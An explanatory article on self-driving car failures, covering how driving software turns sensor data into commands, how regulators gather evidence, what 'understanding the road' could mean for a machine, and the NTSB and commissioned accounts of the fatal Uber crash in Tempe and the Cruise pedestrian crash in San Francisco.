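# Autonomous vehicle failures and what they reveal about machine understanding of the road

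## How a self-driving car works and what counts as a failure

A self-driving car uses software to steer, brake and accelerate based on data from its sensors, with no person working the controls. The idea predates modern deep learning. An early neural network called ALVINN turned images of the road into steering commands, and in 2009 Google began the project that became Waymo, which now leads the driverless taxi business. By August 2026, Waymo's cars had covered more than 200 million miles without a human driver. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are among the companies building rival systems.

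Self-driving cars have struck people their sensors had detected, driven past stopped school buses, slowed for floodwater without stopping, and entered closed freeway lanes. These failures might come from gaps in the software's working model of the road, or the software might have no such model and respond to surface patterns instead. Distinguishing these explanations requires some knowledge of how the software turns sensor data into driving commands.

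### From sensors to steering

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical design of a self-driving car as a chain of separate stages. If the car is on a two-lane city street and a delivery van is standing half in the lane ahead, data about the van goes through every stage.

A self-driving car first senses its surroundings. Cameras record colour and can read signs and traffic lights. Lidar bounces laser light off objects to measure their distance and shape. Radar measures speed and works through rain, fog and dust that obscure a camera's view. Waymo uses all three, while Tesla uses cameras alone, on the theory that enough training data makes up for the missing sensors. The software also works out the car's position, usually by matching sensor readings to a stored map.

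Detection then separates the van from the road and the buildings behind it. Classification labels it a van rather than a bus or a skip. Tracking matches the van in the current data to the van in the previous instant's data to calculate its speed, which here is zero. Prediction forecasts where each road user will go over the next several seconds. At 30 mph the car covers about 13 metres a second, so the forecast must include oncoming traffic well beyond the van. The planner chooses a path and a speed, either waiting or pulling out across the centre line, and control converts that choice into steering, throttle and braking.

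A parked van and a van queueing at a red light both have a speed of zero, and they can also have the same position, size and label. A self-driving car should pass the first but wait behind the second. An empty driver's seat, hazard lights or a red signal further up the road would help tell them apart, but only if that information reaches the planner.

High-definition maps can supply some of the facts a self-driving car needs. They record the meaning of a road's features as well as its geometry, so the software could already have the information that a stopped van is in a loading bay. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Waymo calls its maps a "prior", meaning an expectation the car has before new evidence arrives. The company treats the map as one more input, which frees the onboard computer to work on what is new, such as a detour or a temporary stop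 sign. Maps cost money to keep current, though, and some of Waymo's rivals consider them unnecessary.

### Modular systems and end-to-end models

A modular system keeps the stages separate, so engineers can test each one against its own target and, when the car drives badly, look for the stage that failed. Problems arise where one stage passes information to the next. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that a detector can score well on measures that have little to do with planning, while the planner may get a late, simplified summary that lacks much of what the sensors recorded. In early systems, a programmer decided what that summary contained. For a vehicle, it might include the type, the speed and whether a turn signal was on, but not whether the driver's seat was empty.

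An end-to-end model is a neural network that engineers train as a whole to turn sensor data into a driving plan. Training usually starts with imitation. The network processes recordings of human driving and outputs a plan for each moment. Wherever the plan differs from what the human did, the training procedure adjusts every layer, including those nearest the cameras. Engineers don't have to specify that an empty seat in a parked van matters. If the seat helps predict what human drivers did, the network may come to use it, or it may use something else that happened to accompany parked vans in the recordings. A second phase, reinforcement learning, rewards safer and smoother outcomes, often in simulated versions of rare events.

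Tesla switched to a single network in 2024, when version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code. *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, quotes Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, conceding that the modular approach was "so much easier to debug". Tesla gave up that approach because writing human values into code was so difficult.

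The term "end-to-end" once meant a network that went directly from camera images to steering commands. Guan and colleagues note that many current models called end-to-end still produce explicit intermediate outputs, such as maps of occupied space or lists of objects. Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo says the term describes a way of training a network and doesn't specify its architecture.

In *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), Waymo describes a driving system with three main components. A fast component combines camera, lidar and radar data to identify objects, while a slower vision-language model (a network that handles both images and text) interprets the whole scene. The third component uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and to propose a path. During training, corrections pass back through all three components, as in any end-to-end model, but the system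 still produces an explicit list of objects and road layout. A separate validation layer checks each proposed path.

In *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (Axios, 2026), Waymo's Srikanth Thirumalai says that pure end-to-end systems cannot meet the company's safety bar at the scale on which it operates. Axios notes that the standards Waymo recommends favour Waymo itself, which has the longest head start. Understanding AI suspects that supporters and critics of end-to-end systems both exaggerate the gap between their designs, since Wayve's diagram of its supposedly pure design includes a "safety expert sub-system". Anyone studying failures needs to know whether a design leaves a readable record. If the system keeps an explicit object list, an engineer can check whether a particular van was on it. A network without such a list leaves only internal numbers, which someone has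 to interpret.

### Who is driving, and where

The standard vocabulary comes from SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers. Its *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) distinguishes six levels of driving automation.

| Level | What the system does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No sustained driving | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Drives, with help |
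| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Supervises constantly and remains the driver |
| 3 | All the driving, in some conditions | Takes over when the system asks |
| 4 | All the driving within set limits, including a safe stop if something fails | Rides as a passenger |
| 5 | All the driving, everywhere | Rides as a passenger |

Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance, and a system at Levels 3 to 5 is an automated driving system, or ADS. According to SAE's wall chart, *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), "you are driving" when driver assistance is on, even if your feet are off the pedals, but you are not driving when an ADS is on, even if you sit in the driver's seat.

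The levels describe the role that a feature's designers gave the human, though people often read them as a scale of skill. What the human does in practice doesn't change the level, so someone who ignores the road with adaptive cruise control on is still the driver. Tesla's supervised version of Full Self-Driving can complete an entire city trip, but it counts as Level 2 because a person must watch throughout. A level applies to the feature in use, so one car can offer several. Automatic emergency braking has no level because it operates only for a moment.

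Every ADS below Level 5 has an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which it is approved to drive. The ISO/SAE standard *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) gives as examples a Level 3 feature for heavy traffic on freeways and a Level 4 feature for one mapped city centre. The domain affects how any failure should be judged. If a car mishandles snow when its domain excludes snow, the failure raises the question of why the car was driving in snow, which is separate from whether it can drive.

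A driverless car can also get information or advice from a person elsewhere, which is called remote assistance. The assistant does not steer. A car stuck behind a van, for example, might send its camera view to an assistant, who would judge whether the van is parked. The software would keep driving, using the answer as one more input. *SAE Revises Levels of Vehicle Automation*, in the trade magazine Assembly, reported that the 2021 revision of the SAE standard separately defined remote driving, in which a human operates the vehicle from a distance.

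### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

Researchers can test a planner cheaply against recordings. In an open-loop test, the model receives sensor data from a real drive and outputs a plan, and the tester measures the plan's average distance from the path the human took. The plan doesn't affect the recording, so if it would take the car slightly too close to a van, the next frame still shows the road from the human driver's position.

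Open-loop tests, which compare a model's plan with what a recorded human driver did, hide how small errors build up. A car that drifts off the human's path soon reaches positions that are rare in the model's training data, where the model's next output is likely to be worse. The scoring also counts a safe plan to overtake a van as an error if the recorded driver waited behind it. If half the drivers in a dataset waited and half pulled out, a model that minimises its average error may produce a plan midway between the two, which leaves the car partly across the centre line without completing the manoeuvre. Guan and colleagues add that a model can do well in open-loop tests by relying on the car's own current motion.

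In a closed-loop test, the plan moves a simulated car, and the model then faces the scene that results. This shows whether the model can recover from its own mistakes and how it copes when other drivers react. However, the simulator may not look or behave enough like a real street, and closed-loop tests also need far more computing. A compromise called non-reactive simulation uses real sensor recordings and scores what would follow from the plan, while the surrounding traffic moves as it did in the recording. Sources use these terms differently. When Waymo criticises "open-loop" simulation, it means replayed traffic that ignores the car, which is closer to what Guan and colleagues call non-reactive. Results from one type of test do not carry over to the others.

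### Kinds of failure

The van can produce several sorts of failure, and news coverage tends to run them together.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, defines a crash more broadly than most people would. Its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) includes any physical impact with a road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. A car is "involved" even if it touches nothing, as long as its braking or steering contributed to somebody else's impact. Companies must report qualifying crashes if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds beforehand, even if the software handed back control just before impact.

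If the car crosses a solid line to get around the van, it commits a traffic violation, whether or not anyone is nearby. In a near miss, luck or someone else's reflexes prevent a crash, as when the car pulls out and an oncoming cyclist has to swerve. Near misses seldom leave a public record because NHTSA's reporting order covers crashes, though the agency may investigate incidents without one. A stranded car stops behind the van and stays there, blocking the street. Its designers may have intended this, since a Level 4 system that cannot continue is supposed to stop safely, but the car can still hold up a fire engine.

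Unlike all of these, a software defect is a property of the fleet rather than an event. Every car with the same release has it, including cars that have never encountered the situation that exposes it. US law treats driving software as vehicle equipment, so a company can recall it, and the recall may consist of a wireless update that the cars have already received. A defect can exist without causing a crash. When Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles over how it behaved around school buses, the company knew of 12 citations and no collisions. Crashes also happen without defects, for instance when another driver rear-ends a stationary robotaxi.

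### Where the evidence comes from

Much of the public record on defects comes from the manufacturers. Under the federal rule, *49 C.F.R. Part 573*, a company must report a defect to NHTSA within five working days of determining that it is safety-related, and NHTSA publishes the company's report. Waymo's school-bus filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), is good evidence of what Waymo concedes, which software releases it covers and when the fix went out, but weaker evidence of the cause. Waymo attributes the behaviour to a change in how the software predicted other road users' intentions. It supplies no data that would let a reader check this, and the "Description of the cause" box is empty.

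According to NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls*, a defect investigation determines whether a suspected defect poses an unreasonable risk to safety that may warrant a recall. An open investigation is therefore not a finding of fault, and NHTSA can open one on little evidence. It opened the file titled *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) after a single media report, with no crash on record, because it reasoned that a fleet driving about two million miles a week had probably done the same thing before.

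The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is a separate federal agency that investigates accidents to establish a probable cause and recommend changes. It cannot order recalls. The company under investigation is usually a party to the process, which gives investigators access to people and data that outsiders lack. Early releases carry a warning that the facts may change, but they can be revealing. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), for example, includes the exact question that a Waymo car sent to a remote assistant and the one-word reply.

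There are two main sources for estimating crash rates, and both are limited. The first is the crash reports that companies file with NHTSA, which the agency releases. NHTSA cautions in *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* that it reproduces the reports as submitted, that early versions may be incomplete, and that companies need not disclose how far their cars have driven. Without mileage, we can learn little about safety from crash counts. Companies may also ask to keep confidential the software version, the narrative, and whether the car was inside its operational design domain, which are the details someone investigating a failure would want first. The second source is the companies' own analyses, which can use their mileage data. Waymo (2026) compared its crashes over 220 million miles with those of human drivers in the same areas, but Waymo chose the comparison, and nobody could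 do the analysis without its data.

None of this normally includes the software's internal state. NHTSA's letter to Waymo in the school-bus case, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), shows some of what is missing. The agency asked for video synchronised with displays of the car's planned paths and its predictions for other road users, an explanation of the decisions involved, and further views of perception and planning wherever the video did not explain the behaviour. A bystander has only the video. If it shows the car sitting behind the parked van for four minutes, the software may have classed the van as queueing, recognised that it was parked but found the gap too narrow, predicted that an oncoming cyclist would turn, or sent a question to a remote assistant who had not yet answered. The footage would look the same in every case. The logs could help distinguish some of these explanations,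 but Guan and colleagues warn that when a network's parts were trained together, even the developers may struggle to trace the behaviour to one component.

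## What it would mean for a machine to understand the road

A Tesla kept stopping abruptly at one spot, with nothing in its way. Its owner eventually noticed a roadside billboard showing a sheriff holding up a stop sign. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, retells the story in *AI's challenge of understanding the world* (2023) and calls it a failure of understanding, because the software recognised a stop sign but missed the context.

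We might learn from complete logs what the software detected and planned, but that wouldn't settle whether Mitchell is right, because "understanding" can mean several things, and a system can have it in one sense and lack it in another. She might mean that the car did the wrong thing, that its software had no internal record of the sign being part of a picture, or that it reacted to red octagons instead of to whatever requires a driver to stop.

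### Three senses of understanding

Behavioural understanding means acting correctly across the relevant situations, including altered and unfamiliar ones. To test it for stop signs, engineers could show a car real signs that are faded or tilted, then signs on billboards, on the back of a lorry and in the hands of a crossing guard. Driving correctly in every case would be evidence that the car understands stop signs in this sense, though a failure that recurs whenever a sign appears in an advertisement would be evidence against it. No finite test can settle the matter, because the car might fail on the next variation, so behavioural understanding is best treated as a matter of degree.

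Representational understanding means holding internal states that track objects, road layout and likely events. The most demanding version is a world model, which the deep learning researcher Yann LeCun defines in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) as a model that predicts the next state of the world from its present state and an action the system might take. Some models predict without considering actions, as astronomers do with planets they cannot move, but a car needs to consider them because an oncoming cyclist may brake if the car pulls out around a parked van and ride on if it waits.

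Researchers can look for such states inside a network, as in an experiment Mitchell describes. A group generated 20 million sequences of random legal moves in the board game Othello and trained a network to predict the next move. The network received only text symbols, with no rules and no picture of a board. The group then trained probes, small networks that take the main network's internal activity as input, and these could identify which squares held black pieces, white pieces or none. When the researchers altered the internal activity, the network's predicted moves changed to match, so the network was using its record of the board.

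Good evidence of representational understanding in a driving model would be a probe that recovers the position of a parked van, together with a change of plan when researchers alter that internal position. If the plan stays the same, the model may be storing the van's position without using it, since information in a network doesn't always affect its output. A probe that finds nothing is weaker evidence, because the information may be there in a form the probe can't detect.

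Causal understanding means choosing actions because of the features that make them right, so that changing those features changes the action. The obvious test is to change one feature of a scene and keep the rest fixed. If a light turns from red to green, the plan should change, and if only the clouds change, it shouldn't. *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (Elluswamy, 2026) explains that a network might fail because it has to compress roughly two billion units of sensor data into two outputs, steering and acceleration, and could learn to brake for shaking tree branches. *Driving The Long Tail*, by Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) of Mobileye, which supplies driving technology to carmakers, describes a more plausible mistake, in which a model decides whether to stop or go by what the surrounding drivers do. That shortcut would work at most traffic lights but fail when the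 car in front ran a red.

LeCun also uses the word "causal", but for models that predict the effects of actions. Here, causal understanding concerns why the system chose its action. A system can have one kind without the other. A device that braked whenever a signal was red would respond to the right feature without predicting anything, while a car with an excellent world model might still stop for the wrong reason.

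None of this requires consciousness, since the tests would give the same results whether or not the car had experiences. Whether understanding requires the ability to explain oneself is more contentious. Mitchell treats this ability as a hallmark of human understanding, since people have mental models of themselves as well as of the world, and use them to account for their decisions. But house cats can plan highly complex actions, as LeCun (2026) notes in lecture slides, without being able to explain them. Drivers often brake before they can say why. A language model can also write a plausible reason for a manoeuvre it had no part in choosing. So it seems better to treat explanation as a separate ability, which may or may not accompany the other three.

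### A car driven by a table

Suppose a car's software is just an enormous table. Each row pairs one possible history of sensor readings with the steering and pedal command that an excellent driver, given unlimited time, chose for it. In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block described a similar machine for holding conversations. Alex Kendall, who runs Wayve, says in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that with unlimited training data, a driving model would be "really just a lookup data table", which he considers neither economically nor technically feasible.

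He is right about feasibility. The tiny world model that Wayve put on the road in 2018 simulated an image of only 30 by 3 pixels. If each pixel can take 256 values, there are 256⁹⁰ possible images, or more than 10²¹⁶, compared with roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

The complete table would still have perfect behavioural understanding, because its rows include every altered and unfamiliar situation. It would lack representational understanding, because no part of it tracks a van or a child or predicts what happens next. Someone could add a second table that pairs each situation and action with the situation that follows, which would almost exactly meet LeCun's definition of a world model. LeCun would probably still find it inadequate, because he argues that useful prediction needs an abstract representation that leaves out unpredictable details, and a table of raw readings includes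 them all.

It is hard to say whether the table has causal understanding. When the light turns green, the software looks up a row with a different command, and when only the clouds change, it looks up a row with the same command. The table therefore passes every test that changes one feature at a time, yet nothing in it identifies the light as the reason for stopping. The driver who filled in the rows had that reason, but the table records only the resulting commands. The table has causal understanding if "because" means a reliable pattern of dependence, but not if the system itself must pick out the relevant feature. This distinction makes no difference to a passenger as long as the table is complete.

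The passenger should care as soon as a row is missing. Suppose the table has no entry for a child in a dinosaur costume on a particular crossing. The software then needs a fallback. It could stop the car, which is sensible on a quiet street and dangerous on a freeway, or it could use the most similar row, which requires a measure of similarity. If it compares images pixel by pixel, the closest match may well be the same crossing with nobody on it, because a small child occupies few pixels, and the command in that row is to keep going. A better measure would treat a child in a costume as similar to a child in a coat. But to do that, the software must pick out people and ignore clothing, which is the kind of representation the table was supposed to make unnecessary.

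Unlike the complete table, real driving models don't cover every situation in advance. Kendall describes driving as "all about generalization", the ability to handle things absent from the training data. His example from the day of the interview was a road worker unrolling some sort of carpet at a pedestrian crossing. Elluswamy reports that Tesla's software drove in China before the company had any Chinese training data. If these accounts are accurate, the models do more than retrieve stored scenes. The accounts don't show which similarities the networks have learned to rely on.

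Filling in the missing rows one by one is a poor remedy. *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) calculates how much training it would take. Suppose a rare scene makes up a fraction p of the training data. After T training steps, the network has processed it about pT times, and each time the adjustment pushes in the same, correct direction. Common scenes often have several right answers, but the recording contains only one, so the adjustments from them scatter at random. This scatter grows in proportion to √(T/d), where d is the number of dimensions in the network's input. Dividing the useful push by the scatter gives p√(Td). That ratio must reach about one for the network to learn the rare scene, so T must be at least about 1/(dp²), which means that a scene ten times rarer needs a hundred times as much training.

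The amount of data needed to reduce errors depends on how sharply the frequency of scenes falls from common to rare. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assume that the frequency of the r-th most common scene is proportional to r^(−β), where a smaller β means more of the probability lies in rare scenes. Cutting the error rate a hundredfold then takes about 10⁸ times as much data at β = 2, and 10²⁰ times as much at β = 1.25. They derive this for a network with one hidden layer and artificial data, and only conjecture that deeper networks do worse. Mobileye also has an interest in the result, because it has its own tool for finding rare failures. Still, the result gives a plausible reason why a car could drive very well for months and then mishandle something a learner driver would find easy.

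### The argument from inhuman errors

Failures of that sort invite an argument that appears, in some form, after almost every widely reported incident:

1. The car did something no competent driver would do.
2. Anyone who understood the situation would not have done it.
3. So the car does not understand.

Igal Raichelgauz, who heads the driving-software company Autobrains, makes a similar argument in a 2026 opinion piece for CTech. He cites two Waymo recalls of about 3,800 vehicles each, one because the cars could continue into flooded roads and the other because they could enter closed freeway construction zones. He writes that an experienced driver instinctively understands that standing water may hide a washed-out road. Raichelgauz sells a competing approach, but many people with no commercial interest in the question would agree with him.

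The opening premise is often false. People drive into floodwater every year, and some drown. Calling those drivers incompetent for doing so would make the premise true by definition, and the argument would then hold cars to a standard that many licensed drivers fail. Other errors, including the billboard, fit the premise better. An essay in The Next Web (2021) describes cars that brake hard for "obstacles" no person would stop for, which surprises the drivers behind. Even these errors mainly show that the software works differently from a person. The difference might lie in the car's sensors, as when it brakes for a cloud of exhaust that its lidar registers as a surface.

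A driver who knows exactly what a red light means can still run one while arguing with a passenger, so people can understand the road and still act wrongly. It is harder to excuse software this way. Elluswamy boasts that the computer is never distracted and "doesn't argue with its spouse". If so, its lapses need another explanation, and the critic will say that the most likely one is a lack of understanding.

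Other explanations are possible, though. The software may never have received the relevant information. As Srikanth Thirumalai of Waymo told Axios, "The AI can only make sense of what it sees". The software may also reach the right interpretation too late. For example, Waymo relies on its vision-language model to interpret a police officer's hand signals at a collision, but concedes that such models are too slow for real-time control.

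A system may also understand a scene but rank its goals badly. Elluswamy shows a Tesla with a clear view ahead moving into the empty oncoming lane to avoid a giant puddle. With the same information but slightly different priorities, the software would have driven through the water. Waymo describes a harder case, in which a vehicle is on fire and the lane beside it is physically clear. The company's vision-language model can supply a signal that prompts the car to turn round or take another route. If a car drove past the flames anyway, that signal might have been missing, or the planner might have given it too little weight.

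Bad priorities are a convincing alternative to a lack of understanding only if the system represents the consequences and discounts them. A driver who sees a child in the road but cares more about being on time understands the situation and is dangerous. It is hard to say the same of a driver who recognises deep water, knows the word for it, and treats it as a reason to slow down a little, because part of understanding deep water is knowing what it does to cars.

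Even if both premises hold, a single lapse can't support such a broad conclusion. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua distinguish one-off failures, caused by something like an odd camera frame, from reproducible ones, such as a system missing a fallen motorcyclist in the road every time the conditions roughly match. Ordinary training minimises the average error, which such a rare scene barely affects. They propose minimising the error in the worst scenario instead. Each scenario's error is averaged over many variations, so a consistent failure counts far more than one strange frame.

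Mobileye's tool, called Meteor, finds these scenarios by proposing an explanation for a failure and testing it. It might propose that a model gives too little weight to a visible person unless it detects a head, torso and legs in the usual arrangement. Meteor then retrieves scenes in which a car bonnet hides someone's feet or loose clothing hides a body's outline, and checks whether the error there is well above average. If it is, the failure reveals something general about how the model recognises people, but not whether it understands traffic lights.

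A defensible version of the argument would support only the conclusion that a car lacks causal understanding of one kind of situation. It would require evidence that the car repeatedly failed across variations of that situation, that its software had detected the relevant features in time, and that its priorities don't explain the failures. This version is much harder to establish than the original because most of that evidence would have to come from the car's own systems.

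### What critics and developers believe

Critics often describe the problem as a lack of common sense. Mitchell's 2023 essay attributes it to the absence of "rich internal models of the world" that reflect causes as well as correlations. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote the same year, in *Face it, self-driving cars still haven’t earned their stripes*, that a driverless car's safety depends too much on "the vagaries of data, and not enough on reasoning". He accepted that rain and snow had become less of a problem, but thought that cars still struggled with rare situations, which their data may not cover.

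Mitchell's later work concentrates on how to test such claims. In the abstract of her 2025 NeurIPS keynote, *On the Science of "Alien Intelligences"*, she still describes AI systems as struggling in "unhumanlike ways" on real tasks. She attributes this partly to the field's neglect of sound experimental methods, and recommends borrowing some from researchers who study babies and animals. Those researchers cannot ask their subjects what they understand, so they vary the situation and observe how the subjects respond.

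Two other prominent critics now put more emphasis on the people who support the cars. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, counts three crews supporting Waymo's service. One answers passengers' calls, another can give a car instructions, such as to ignore a traffic signal that has lost power, and a third, made up of gig workers, shuts doors that passengers leave open. Brooks also predicts that no robot before 2050 will understand the existence of humans as a six-year-old does. Missy Cummings, who directs George Mason University's autonomy and robotics centre, told Physics Today (2026) that no truly self-driving cars exist, because remote operators are "babysitting" all of them.

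Dependence on people shows that the software sometimes lacks an answer, or that its makers don't trust the answer it has, but it is weaker evidence about understanding in general. LeCun thinks future AI systems should be able to judge how reliable their own predictions are, and a car that called for human help at exactly the right moments, rather than at random, would have some of that ability. Cummings comes closer to denying that cars have representational understanding when she says in a podcast interview with The Deep View that they have difficulty "seeing the correct representation of the world".

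LeCun bases his own case against current systems on how people learn. In his slides, he notes that a 17-year-old can learn to drive in about 20 hours and asks why we still don't have Level 5 cars. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports that he made a similar point on stage in Paris in 2026. The 17-year-old already has years of experience with moving objects and other people, which is why LeCun wants to build world models first. His new company, AMI Labs, is trying to do this with a reported $1 billion in seed funding. The comparison is strong evidence that driving systems learn inefficiently, but weaker evidence about what a trained system understands. The absence of Level 5 cars is weaker evidence still, because a car can drive well in one city without reaching Level 5.

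Developers reply that they already have world models, but they use the term for different things. Waymo uses it for the model behind its driving software, which explicitly lists objects and road layout. *The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) uses it for a simulator that generates artificial camera and lidar data. Tesla also has a simulator, a network that takes the previous state and the current action and produces the next state, which matches LeCun's definition exactly. But Tesla uses it to test and train a separate network that drives the car, so the simulator's existence doesn't show that the car predicts the results of its actions on the road.

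Kendall makes the more ambitious claim that world models improve Wayve's driving directly. He credits them when a car edges forward at a junction until it has a clear view, or slows down in fog. But careful human drivers do both, so a network could have learned either habit by imitation. One of Elluswamy's clips is stronger evidence. A car ahead loses its grip and begins to spin away from the Tesla's path, and the Tesla slows before the other car has hit the barrier and come back towards it. This looks like prediction, although a network might also have learned to slow down whenever a nearby car moves oddly. Someone would have to vary the scene to find out which it was, for example by having the other car spin where it could not come back.

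Mobileye's Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua concede the most to the critics, writing that "shortcut learning is rampant" in self-driving. They expect extra training targets, such as maps and object tracking, and a deliberate search for failures to help. Techtime's *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems* describes another addition, which trains the software on how one decision changes other people's behaviour and how their reactions then affect the car. At a school pickup, for instance, the car would slow down because of the children on the pavement and the double-parked parents, even when its lane is clear.

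## Detecting, identifying and remembering objects

A driver who sees a cyclist pass behind a parked bus expects her to come out at the other end. To do the same, a self-driving car must detect her, classify her, predict her path, and keep track of her while the bus hides her. Psychologists who study this last ability in babies call it object permanence.

Object permanence is hard to engineer because tracking software needs a rule for what to do when it stops detecting an object, such as a cyclist hidden behind a bus. If the software deletes the cyclist immediately, the planner won't account for them when the car reaches the end of the bus. If it keeps every lost object for a long time, the car brakes for people who are no longer nearby.

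A car can have some of these abilities without the others. Investigators of two of the worst crashes on record had the software's logs, which help show which ability failed.

### The Tempe crash

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across Mill Avenue, a wide road with a 45 mph limit, where there was no crosswalk. The car was a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's experimental driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last few seconds before the crash.

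| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
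| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The car first detected the woman from about 350 feet away, and it could have stopped in less than half that distance even within the braking limits that Uber had set. The system tracked her until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian, and until the last 1.5 seconds, none of the paths it predicted for her entered the car's lane.

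The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the same investigation, explains how the predictions worked. The software gave most objects a goal based on their class, such as continuing along the lane for a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane. It combined this goal with the object's tracking history, meaning its earlier positions, to predict likely paths. Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the history, which left it with a single position and no way to work out speed or direction. An object classed as "other" had no goal either, so the software treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the way.

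Each time the label changed, the system treated the woman as a stationary object in another lane. When a label lasted a moment longer, the system could treat her as a vehicle or a bicycle travelling along the road. She was actually walking across it, and a straight line through her earlier positions would have run into the car's lane.

The lidar had a clear view of her during those seconds. The software lost the record of her movement because it discarded an object's history whenever the object's label changed. A person who can't tell whether an animal at the roadside is a dog or a fox still knows that it is the same animal as a second ago and that it is heading for the road.

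The NTSB adds that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software did not assign people away from a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road. It could still use a person's measured speed to predict that she would cross, as long as it kept classifying her as a pedestrian. Consistently classifying the woman as a pedestrian might therefore have been enough to save her, even without special provision for jaywalkers.

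The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. The software then withheld braking for one second. Uber had added this delay, called action suppression, because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently and unnecessarily. The software was supposed to check the hazard during that second while the operator took over, but she got no alert that the delay had begun. By the end of the delay, the car could not avoid the crash within Uber's limits. In that case, the software was designed to sound a warning and slow the car gradually, without braking hard to reduce the force of the impact.

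The delay probably mattered less than the lost history. Deceleration that builds at 5 m/s³ takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², which is longer than the time left before impact. Braking immediately within those limits would have cut the impact speed only from 39 mph to about 35.

Volvo's own emergency braking might have done much better, but Uber's system switched it off while driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank competing commands. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, Volvo's system avoided the crash in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement. In the other three, it reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph.

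The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down six seconds before the crash and up again about one second before it. When police repeated the drive under the same lighting, the officer at the wheel could see a stand-in for the pedestrian from 637 feet away.

The agency also blamed Uber's "inadequate safety culture", Arizona's weak oversight, and the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. Uber had cut its crews from two people to one the previous autumn, rarely checked the cabin video that would have shown phone use, and had no safety division. Its operator training covered jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered them. The company therefore expected people to cross in places where its software did not assign them the goal of crossing.

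Uber's most general remedy was to keep an object's history when its label changes, which should help with anything that is hard to classify. A more specific change let the software consider that pedestrians away from crosswalks might cross the road. Uber also removed action suppression, allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash, and left Volvo's system on. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the revised software identified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the point of the original impact and stopped the car in time. Uber made these changes with this crash in mind, so the simulation doesn't show how well they would work in other situations.

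### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise (2024) published two investigations it had commissioned. The engineering consultancy Exponent examined what the car did, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what the company told regulators.

The Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side when a traffic light turned green. On the far side of the junction, a woman walked into the crosswalk against the signal, passed through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in front of the Nissan. Cruise's software had detected her more than half a minute before the Cruise car hit her, and it classified and tracked her correctly as she crossed. It also predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision. But it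 used those paths only to check whether either would get in the Cruise car's way, and did not account for what might happen if the Nissan hit her.

The Nissan struck her at about 22 mph, carried her on its bonnet and roof, and threw her into the Cruise car's lane. Within a second of the Nissan's impact, the Cruise car's software was classifying and tracking her only intermittently. It still detected that something was ahead, which was enough to make the car brake, but only a quarter of a second before contact. The car had slowed from 19.1 mph to 18.6 mph when it hit her.

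Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. That is fair for most drivers, but the margin was small. According to Exponent, the car needed to start braking at least 0.78 seconds before contact to avoid her, which was 2.1 seconds after the Nissan struck her. The consultancy says drivers take two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night, so only the quickest would have stopped in time. Others might have hit her at a lower speed, and a cautious driver might have slowed down after seeing her standing in front of the Nissan. Exponent also says the software contributed to the collision by failing to anticipate that she might end up in the car's lane.

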